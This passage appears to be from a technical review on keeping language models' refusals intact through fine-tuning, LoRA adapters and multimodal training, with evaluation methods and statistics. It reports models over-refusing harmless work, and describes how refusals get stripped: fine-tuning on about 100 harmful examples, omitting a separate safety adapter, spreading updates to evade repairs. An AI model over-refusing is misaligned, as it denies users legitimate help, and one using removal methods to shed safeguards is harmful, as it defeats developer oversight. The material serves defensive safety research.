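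The attack success rates come from a single run per model, scored by a program that searches for refusal phrases. The program counts a phrase such as "this is illegal" as a refusal, even if harmful instructions follow it, and it can miss a safe answer that uses none of the listed phrases. CSULoRA's apparent improvement over the original Llama model, from 2.7% to 1.7%, amounts to about five answers on a test of 520 requests, too few to show that the corrected model is safer. The fall from 60.6% is far too large to dismiss as a difference of a few answers, but another judge should confirm it.

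The choice of task may also have favoured CSULoRA. V includes everything the model learned between its base and aligned versions, which normally includes following instructions. A new skill of the same kind may lie largely inside the protected directions. Learning to read images or control a robot could require large changes outside them, and CSULoRA would then weaken the new skill along with the harmful behaviour. Developers also need the base model's weights to calculate V, but Li and colleagues note that Phi-3, for instance, was released only in its aligned form.

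Lee and colleagues tried another correction, removing the two strongest directions from the finished update. This restored refusals in four models after short fine-tuning of the attention weights. But on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and an attacker defeated it by spreading the update over more directions. CSULoRA's adapters also covered only attention weights, so developers should test CSULoRA with adapters on the feedforward matrices, longer training and several random seeds before relying on it.

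A developer who controls the training run should start with replay, since DER had far lower attack success than SafeLoRA on all three tasks with 10% harmful data. Correction is more useful when the adapter is already trained. If correction doesn't bring attack success and over-refusal within the limits set beforehand, the developer can run the original model without the adapter.

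## When in the sequence to do the safety training

Replay and correction protect refusals that a model has already learned. A developer who controls the whole pipeline can also decide when to teach those refusals, which affects how much of the model has to stay frozen. The developer can do the safety training first, last, both before and after teaching a new skill, or across every stage.

### Four sequences

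**Aligning first, then freezing** means that the developer aligns the text model and then trains only the parts around it. The language model has to stay frozen in every later stage, because unfreezing it even once ends the guarantee that its answers to text-only prompts won't change. This order suits an assistant that is already in use and needs to accept pictures or speech. Failures usually involve the new inputs, because the safety training used only text. For example, Meta's frozen vision design for Llama 3 keeps those text-only answers unchanged, but it can't ensure that the model refuses a request written inside a photograph.

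**Repeating alignment after adaptation.** When a skill requires changes to the backbone, the developer can unfreeze it and repeat the safety training afterwards. The developer can also freeze some layers to limit the damage that the second round must repair. The first round may still be useful, since *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that training models to reason masks their safety mechanisms without removing them. LoRA adapters on a few layers made four reasoning models much safer without harming their reasoning. This sequence fails when the second round is too strong, as when Lee, Kim and colleagues restored refusals but lost 22 points of image accuracy. The model is also unsafe between the two rounds, so developers should not release a checkpoint from that period.

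A developer who starts from a base model can teach it every skill before aligning it, so the backbone doesn't need to be frozen for safety during the earlier stages. One round of safety training can then cover text, images and speech together, which suits a company that trains its own model and releases it rarely.

In this sequence, later training can overwrite the new skill. Researchers call the resulting loss of reasoning ability the "safety tax". Any further training, even a small product update, also puts the refusals at risk, so the developer has to protect them or repeat the last stage.

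Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that reasoning models need safety training after they learn to reason. Reasoning data rarely contain anything unsafe to filter out, and learning to reason usually takes longer training and larger weight changes than learning to follow instructions. They conclude that restricting weight changes while the model learns to reason won't work. Their argument is more convincing for long supervised training than for reinforcement learning, where Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

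**Including safety data in every stage** trains refusals alongside each new skill, so this sequence depends least on freezing. It suits a backbone that has to change repeatedly, such as one that learns images and then robot control. Replaying a few safety examples can work, but the right mixture is hard to find.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned two aligned models on 4,000 harmful requests with safe replies, mixed with 4,000 to 20,000 ordinary instructions. More ordinary data preserved general ability better but reduced the gain in safety. Among the ordinary instruction datasets, LIMA gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of general ability, while OpenOrca gave the smallest gain and loss. A developer may therefore have to search for a new mixture at every stage. The safety data can also miss a kind of input. When Lee, Kim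 and colleagues mixed in safety examples with pictures, the model's refusals of harmful text requests stayed weak.

### What released models did

Technical reports on open vision-language models describe which parts were frozen more clearly than they describe safety training. The table covers *Eagle 2* (2025), *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen2.5-VL row covers only pre-training, and the SAIL-VL2 row covers only post-training.

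| Model | Stages in order | Parts frozen | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle 2 | Connector; full model on broad data; full model on selected instructions | All but the connector, in the first stage only | None among the three stages |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Image encoder; encoder and language model; the same with longer inputs | Language model, in the first stage only | None among these stages |
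| InternVL3.5 | Joint training on text and images; supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning; two further stages for a faster version | Nothing in joint training; all but a small router in the very last stage; unspecified for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No separate stage |
| SAIL-VL2 | Basic fine-tuning; fine-tuning on long reasoning; reinforcement learning; fine-tuning on mixed thinking styles; reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | Nothing in basic fine-tuning; unspecified in the outline of later stages | No stage named for it |
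| Qwen3-VL | Projector; full model in three stages; supervised fine-tuning; distillation on text; reinforcement learning | Encoder and language model, in the first stage; nothing in the next three; mostly unspecified afterwards | No separate stage; a filter removes potentially harmful examples from the fine-tuning data |

These recipes freeze the language model mainly at the start of training. Qwen3-VL's first stage used 67 billion tokens, about 3% of the total for its four pre-training stages, and every weight was trainable in the other three. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) and *POINTS-Seeker* (2026) also describe a first stage that trains only the projector. This brief freeze lets the projector learn useful outputs before the language model changes, but it can't protect refusals in later stages.

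Developers use text data to preserve language ability after unfreezing the backbone. InternVL3.5's joint training used about one part text to 2.5 parts multimodal data, and a third of Qwen3-VL's 1.2 million fine-tuning examples were text only. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a first fine-tuning stage with nine text examples for every multimodal one, followed by a stage that integrates the two. This is similar to including safety data in every stage, but the aim is to protect reasoning and language skills.

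The word "alignment" in these reports can mislead a reader looking for information about safety. Qwen3-VL's first stage is called "Vision-Language Alignment", but it trains the projector on captions and similar data. The last stage includes "preference alignment", which rewards helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style. The tests listed under alignment measure instruction following and errors about images. None of this shows whether the model refuses harmful requests.

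Yet a Qwen3-VL model refused 78.0% of one set of harmful questions about pictures in the tests described earlier. It may have inherited refusals from its language model or learned them from a teacher model during distillation, or the developers may have done safety training that the recipe doesn't list. An outside developer therefore can't tell from the recipe which of the four sequences the model followed, and anyone building on the model has to measure its refusals before deciding what to freeze.

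InternVL3.5's faster version shows that the final training stage can change behaviour even when the language model is frozen. Its router determines whether each image patch reaches the language model as 256 vectors or as 64. The second-to-last stage trains the model to give similar answers in both cases by comparing its outputs with those of a frozen copy that always receives 256. This would help preserve refusals if the training examples included harmful requests. The last stage trains only the router. Since this changes what the frozen model receives, safety tests should run with the router switched on.

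### Safety training as a LoRA adapter

A developer who does the safety training last can freeze the skilled model and train a LoRA adapter on refusals. The frozen weights then hold the skill and the adapter holds the new safety behaviour, which reverses their usual roles.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model. They trained each version on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either rank-4 LoRA or full fine-tuning. They measured safety with StrongREJECT, a set of 310 harmful requests, and used mathematics, science and programming tests to measure the effect on reasoning.

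Full fine-tuning made the models safe but clearly reduced their accuracy. With LoRA, the best 7B checkpoints matched or slightly exceeded the original model in mathematics and programming and fell slightly below it in science. Their safety score was about 0.03 lower than after full fine-tuning, a difference of roughly nine requests. The 14B model was about as safe with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, but it had a small but persistent loss of accuracy.

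The comparison probably understates how well full fine-tuning can do. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, although LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. LoRA learned to refuse well at this rate, so the rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning. Some of the lost accuracy also came from over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming tasks. The training data may have added to the problem, since every example had a single sentence of reasoning before the refusal.

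Mou and colleagues made a similar comparison on models trained to follow instructions rather than to reason at length. They trained on 4,000 jailbreak examples with safe replies, either alone or mixed with 12,000 ordinary instructions. The LoRA runs used only the safety data. In the table, the WildJailbreak column shows the attack success rate, the MT-Bench column shows a conversation score out of 10, and the other columns show accuracy in general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

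| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.43% | 71.2% | 80.94% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.22% | 60.4% | 79.69% |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25% | 6.80 | 68.84% | 61.4% | 79.94% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.47% | 70.2% | 81.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.48% | 45.8% | 68.63% |
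| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.34% | 32.6% | 66.28% |
| Full, mixed data | 15.30% | 7.10 | 63.41% | 42.0% | 64.63% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.49% | 45.6% | 68.40% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70% | 6.55 | 56.81% | 10.0% | 40.24% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.00% | 3.08 | 6.25% | 0.4% | 38.96% |
| Full, mixed data | 29.35% | 5.83 | 55.50% | 14.4% | 39.85% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.15% | 6.20 | 53.36% | 12.6% | 40.21% |

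LoRA balanced safety and capability best on all three models. Full fine-tuning on safety data alone gave the lowest attack success but reduced two of the models' MMLU scores to 9.34% and 6.25%. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the models had probably stopped answering properly. Mou and colleagues inspected the answers and found that the models often refused harmless requests. Adding ordinary data repaired most of this damage but left attack success much higher than with LoRA.

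The advantage depended on the training method. With preference pairs instead of refusals to imitate, LoRA lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen only from 40.05% to 29.40%. LoRA also lowered Mistral's MMLU score by about three points. None of the tests in the table uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a developer would still need to measure over-refusal directly.

Adapters can also reduce the compute needed for repeated safety training. In another experiment, Mou and colleagues divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and added one group to the training in each round. Over the three rounds, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama fell from 18.30% to 10.80%, 5.75% and 1.50%, while its MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original. However, the list of attacks was fixed in advance, and real attackers would change their methods after each round.

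### Why a small update may be enough

Training a model to refuse may require changing it much less than training it to reason. Earlier work traced refusals to one or a few directions in a model's internal vectors. If a model can already interpret a request and produce a refusal, training only has to strengthen the connection between the two. If reasoning training masks the model's safety mechanisms rather than removing them, the necessary change would be smaller still.

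Full fine-tuning can change a model more than safety training requires. In the 14B reasoning model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that it spread the update over the equivalent of roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers. With LoRA, one direction per matrix was enough for the best balance of safety and reasoning. When they adapted only 16 of the 48 layers, the middle ones worked best. Adapting only one matrix in each feedforward block, the up projection, was also enough.

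They explain the benefit of low rank with a simplified model in which one matrix performs an old task, such as reasoning, and has to learn a new one, such as refusing. An adapter of rank r uses q directions for the new task and has r − q to spare. The best choice of q minimises

F(q) = a · Σ σᵢ(new)² over i > q, plus b · Σ σᵢ(old)² over i > r − q

Here σᵢ is the strength of a task's i-th direction, with directions ordered from strongest to weakest, and a and b are positive constants. The first sum is the part of the new task that the adapter hasn't learned. The second is the part of the old task that remains. It counts as an error because inputs for the old task appear in the new data only as noise, so the optimiser can reduce the error by deleting the old skill.

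Suppose refusing needs one direction and the adapter has rank 4. Once the adapter has learned to refuse, its three spare directions delete the three strongest directions of the old task (here, reasoning). Reasoning loses 3% of its squared strength if it is spread evenly over 100 directions, but 75% if it is spread evenly over only four. A rank-1 adapter has no spare directions with which to delete the old task. Full fine-tuning has no limit on rank, so in this model it deletes the old task completely if training runs to the end.

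The result supports using a very low rank to add refusals to a model with a complex skill, but real networks have many layers, and developers stop training before the old skill is gone. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where LoRA did not give a good balance between safety and capability. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning, and so more easily damaged. But LoRA worked well on the larger instruction-following models that Mou and colleagues used, so the Qwen model's small size may be a better explanation.

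Both studies also propose that LoRA's safety update hardly overlaps with the directions the original weights use most. Mou and colleagues measured a similarity usually below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Some of that difference may arise because one of LoRA's two matrices usually starts as random numbers, and random directions in a high-dimensional space barely overlap with anything. Adapters trained on finance and programming overlapped more and harmed general ability more, which suggests that training content matters too. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman found smaller differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and forcing the overlap down further gave mixed results.

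Low overlap also can't be enough to protect against forgetting, because Shuttleworth and colleagues traced forgetting to new directions that matched none of the original ones. Protection depends on how strongly ordinary inputs activate the adapter. Mou and colleagues have more direct evidence on this. Compared with full fine-tuning, their LoRA safety training changed the model's internal vectors less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks.

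### A safety adapter can be left off

Deleting an adapter restores the original model. This is useful for a task adapter, but deleting a safety adapter removes everything the last stage taught the model about refusing. The Qwen model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak would rise from 7.80% back to 40.05%. A reasoning model would lose this safety training but keep all of its skill.

A safety adapter can be left out by accident. A server that switches between adapters might load a customer's adapter in place of the safety one, or an engineer might copy the main weights to a new system and forget the adapter file. Users can also leave it out deliberately if the developer publishes the weights and the safety adapter as separate files.

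Merging the adapter into the weights before release prevents the accidents. The developer should run the final safety tests on the merged weights, in the number format that users will receive, and keep the unmerged model private. If the adapter has to stay separate, the server should not start without it, and tests should cover every combination of adapters that customers can select.

Merging offers less protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals. The original weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill are public, so a user could download those instead. If the original weights are private, a user with the merged weights can still train on harmful examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues needed only about 100 to remove nearly all refusals from the aligned models they attacked. Only a developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can control whether the safety update stays in place.

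The order of training affects how much safety a model loses if its safety adapter is missing. If the developer aligned the backbone before teaching the new skill, the model may still refuse some requests without the adapter. If the adapter contained all of the safety training, any refusals that remain without it don't come from deliberate training. For a model that will run with interchangeable adapters, this is a good reason to align it before the skill stage as well as after.

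## Testing whether aligned behaviour survived a stage

No order of training guarantees that a model will still refuse harmful requests once its backbone has changed, so the developer has to test whether it does by comparing two versions of the model. The hard part is separating the effect of the training stage from the effects of software changes, judge errors and chance.

### Recording the backbone's results

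Before training starts, the developer should run every test on the backbone and keep each prompt, reply and judgement rather than only the totals, because the later comparison goes prompt by prompt. The record should include the system prompt, the temperature (which sets how randomly the model picks tokens), the reasoning mode, the number format and the chat template (the markers that software places around each turn of a conversation).

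Testing the unchanged backbone twice shows how much its scores vary without further training. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. On 180 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than it needed, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points, so a gap of that size after a stage would be little evidence that the model's behaviour had changed.

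The number of prompts limits how small a loss the test can detect. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect a change only if it was at least 11 to 23 points. One model refused 87% of the requests originally and 79% after training on correct medical advice, but the test was too small to show whether that drop was real. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many prompts.

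A text backbone can't be tested on images. If a later stage will unfreeze the language model, the developer should save the model from the projector-only stage and test it on images to get a baseline.

### Matching the text-only outputs

If the backbone was frozen, the first check is to compare the model's text-only answers from before and after the stage, which doesn't require harmful prompts. The answers should be the same, so any real difference reveals a fault.

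The developer should first check whether the same conversation produces the same tokens for both models. If it doesn't, the chat template, tokenizer or system prompt has changed. If the tokens match, the developer should compare the embeddings that the two models look up for them. Different embeddings mean that the embedding table was trainable, which is an easy mistake to make when adding new tokens to mark where an image begins and ends. Finally, the developer should compare the models' scores for the next token. If those differ, comparing the models layer by layer will locate the cause, such as an inserted layer that still runs when there is no image.

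The scores may differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. *The Token Not Taken* explains that a server processes requests in batches, and a different batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of processors also affected outputs, even when the model always chose the most likely token. It recommends 32-bit precision. Changing one early token can alter the whole reply, so the developer should compare next-token scores on fixed texts, using the same machine and batch size. Running the old model twice shows how much difference to tolerate.

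Whatever the training regime, tests should cover every template that users can reach, including plain text without markers if the service accepts it. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested Llama-2 after repair with RESTA and found that attack success ranged from 2.3% to 66.9%, depending on how well the templates matched.

### Harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and general skill

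The developer should next test harmful requests in the old input type, the new one and both together. Where possible, each request should appear in all three forms, so that a difference in refusals comes from the form, not the subject. *Text2VLM* (2025) converts text prompts into combined text-and-image prompts for this purpose, and found that LLaVA and VILA models refused the combined prompts less often. A text-only test can miss almost all of the damage, as it would have for Gulati and Raval's rank-8 adapter.

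Tests that combine text and pictures need to cover harmful content in the text, in the picture and in both. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also tests pairs in which the text and the picture are harmless separately but harmful together. It is also useful to test harmful text with an unrelated picture, because this shows whether the mere presence of a picture weakens refusals.

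A model that can reason before answering needs testing with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA on 6,000 medical answers, 75% of them subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct answers. On the questions about resources and influence, the model's share of aligned answers was 1.2 points lower than the copy's with reasoning on, which is within the noise, but 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. The model gave harmful medical advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without it. A stage with harmless data may well have a smaller effect, but testing only in the default mode could miss it.

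XSTest tests for over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 200 harmful counterparts. *SafeRI* (2026) uses a benchmark of 1,960 questions with pictures, half in safe contexts and half in unsafe ones. Its score counts both harmful help and needless refusal as errors, so a model that refused everything would get only half the questions right.

General skill also needs more than one test, since a model can improve at school science while getting worse at mathematics. At least one test should require replies of several sentences, because a model that can no longer write them may still do well on multiple-choice questions.

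### Comparing methods at equal task performance

A method that teaches the model very little will look safe. *DataRx* (2026) raised the learning rate tenfold in three models. Task accuracy generally rose, but so did the loss of safety. Comparing one method at a low learning rate with another at a high rate may therefore mainly show which method taught the model more. The developer should set a target score for the new task, save several checkpoints from each method and compare safety among the checkpoints that reach the target.

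Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, make this argument with a large experiment at the National Research Council Canada. They trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions). They applied LoRA at rank 16 or 64 to either two kinds of attention matrix or all linear layers, and trained for five passes through the data.

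They tested each of the resulting 400 checkpoints on 1,840 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and two parts of BeaverTails, using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later, while task accuracy kept rising. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as at the start. Qwen-4B, which began with 27% harmful replies, had improved, and only Llama-1B was worse on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovered. So stopping early isn't automatically safer.

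They also compared LoRA with SafeLoRA. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful replies, both in percent. The LoRA column shows the most accurate checkpoint.

| Model and task | Before | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
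| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 5.1 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 84.8 / 4.5 | 85.9 / 5.8 |

On GSM8K, Llama-8B's safest SafeLoRA checkpoint gained less than 4 points of accuracy, compared with more than 22 for LoRA. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint is a fairer comparison, and it still cut harmful replies by more than half. On Science10k, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was less accurate and less safe than LoRA. The safety figures for the safest checkpoints are probably a little too good, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose those checkpoints using the same prompts on which they report safety. A developer should choose a checkpoint with one set of prompts and report its safety on another.

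### When the judge is wrong

Much of the 48.7% harm rate measured for Qwen-4B after training on ARC may reflect errors by the judge, Llama Guard, rather than a loss of safety. After training on ARC or BoolQ, models often answered safety questions with a single letter or word. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. Across the Qwen-4B checkpoints, the measured harm rate rose with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model (here, GPT-2).

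These replies give no harmful help, but they aren't refusals either. The developer should count them separately and measure perplexity alongside safety. If the deployed model will answer only multiple-choice questions, the harmful requests should be multiple-choice too, since one letter can pick out a dangerous option.

The choice of judge also changed the conclusions for models that wrote normal sentences. For models trained on Alpaca, SORRY-Bench's own evaluator generally marked more responses as compliant than Llama Guard marked as harmful, because a model can answer a harmful request without giving dangerous help. For Llama-1B, the two measures could move in opposite directions during training. The choice of prompts also mattered. After mathematics training, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on one of the BeaverTails sets.

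Searching for refusal phrases would also misclassify one-letter replies. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), for instance, counts every reply without a recognised refusal as a successful attack.

Kaplan argues that a judge's fixed biases largely cancel in a comparison before and after training. This is right if the model's style stays the same, but many stages change it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to a reply, such as its style, could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24, so the judge missed up to 24 more of every 100 harmful replies. A stage that only changed the model's style could therefore appear to improve its safety. *Beyond Creed* (2026) used two judges, which agreed on 83.8% of 4,408 replies, and sent disagreements and borderline cases to a person. For a before-and-after test, people should also read a sample of the replies on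 which both judges agree, since both may make the same mistake.

### How small changes in settings move the score

Repeating the same training with a different random seed can change the result by more than many published differences between methods. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each run with five seeds, which control things like the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 prompts.

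The score also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, and it generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One model criticised the user for a racist request in one run and wrote the racist text in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance for Llama but made no clear difference for Mistral.

In another experiment, training Llama on its own answers to the same questions left its compliance with harmful requests only slightly above the original level. This suggests that the new content caused most of the damage and that LoRA training by itself did little harm. Developers can use the same kind of run as a control when they don't know what caused a loss of aligned behaviour.

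In this study, extra passes left compliance unchanged or raised it, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw harm fall. The learning rates and judges differed, so the two results needn't conflict. It is also unclear which models Fraser and colleagues started from. They call them instruction-tuned but link to the base versions, which may have refused few requests to begin with.

Testing one model several times measures the randomness in its replies. Measuring the effect of the training seed requires repeating the training with different seeds. A developer releasing one model needs the repeated tests, and anyone claiming that one training method is safer than another needs both. The tests should also include the highest sampling temperature that users can choose.

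### A paired test on 520 prompts

Suppose a developer tests a model on the same 520 harmful prompts before and after a stage. The model gives 14 harmful replies before (2.7%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 4.5%) and 30 after (5.8%, with an interval of about 4.1% to 8.1%). The two intervals overlap, but comparing the results prompt by prompt shows more clearly whether the rise is due to chance.

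| | Safe after | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe before | 486 | 20 |
| Harmful before | 4 | 10 |

The 496 prompts with the same result both times provide no evidence about the direction of change. Of the 24 that changed, 20 turned harmful and 4 turned safe. If the stage had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

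p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + C(24,2) + C(24,3) + C(24,4)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 12,951 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.0015

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 24. This is an exact version of McNemar's test. An ordinary test that treated the two sets of results as unrelated would give about 0.014. That test is wrong here because the same prompts appear in both sets, and a prompt that is easy to refuse before the stage is usually easy to refuse afterwards.

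Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend the exact test for detecting lost accuracy. When they reran an unchanged Llama model, or served it with different software or hardware, 1.3 to 2.8% of its scores on general benchmarks flipped, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The same share of 520 prompts would be about 7 to 14 flips. The number of flips is therefore not enough to identify a real loss, which shows up as more flips for the worse than for the better.

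The size of the change matters too. Here the rise is 3.1 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 4.9, so the model would fail a preset limit of one point. If 6 prompts had turned harmful and 4 had turned safe, p would be about 0.75, but the interval would run from −0.8 to 1.6 points, so the result would not show that the model had stayed within the limit.

The p-value depends on the 520 prompts being independent. If many are rewordings of the same request, the 24 changes may amount to far fewer independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which presents a library for such comparisons, notes that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for repeated answers to the same question. Kaplan groups rewordings of one question for the same reason.

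Even with independent prompts, the result applies only to requests like those in the test. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A low p-value on a list of English text requests gives no evidence about requests in other languages, inside pictures or with a new jailbreak, because the list doesn't sample them. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 independent prompts, its true rate of harmful replies to similar requests could still be about 0.6%.

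### Common faults and what to do

| Results | Likely fault | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The same text conversation produces different tokens | Changed template, tokenizer or system prompt | Restore the original and repeat the match check |
| Tokens match, but text outputs differ by more than rounding | A supposedly frozen weight was trainable, often an embedding | Copy back the original weights, refreeze them and retrain the new modules |
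| Text results match, but harmful requests succeed through images or speech | Refusals didn't carry over to the new input | Add refusals in that input type to the training data |
| Harmful replies rise and over-refusal falls, while general skill holds steady | The stage weakened refusals | Go back a checkpoint or remove the adapter, then retrain with replay data |
| Harmful replies are rare, but the model refuses many harmless look-alikes | Too much safety data, or too little variety in it | Add harmless look-alikes with helpful answers |
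| One-word replies, high perplexity and disagreement between judges | The model overfitted to the task's answer format | Go back a checkpoint and mix in ordinary conversations |
| Good safety results, but little progress on the new task | The model has hardly learned the task | Train to the target score before judging safety |
| Safe with reasoning on, harmful with it off | Reasoning hides the change | Keep reasoning on for now, and retrain with replay data in both modes |

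For a system already in use, removing the adapter is the fastest response if it is still separate from the backbone. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint helps only if that checkpoint reached the target score and passed the safety tests.

The developer has to restore the backbone's saved weights before refreezing it. Replay requires another training run. The replayed refusals should give specific reasons in varied words, because *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that stock refusal statements contribute to models refusing harmless requests. After any repair, the developer should repeat every test, using some harmful prompts that were not used in the repair.
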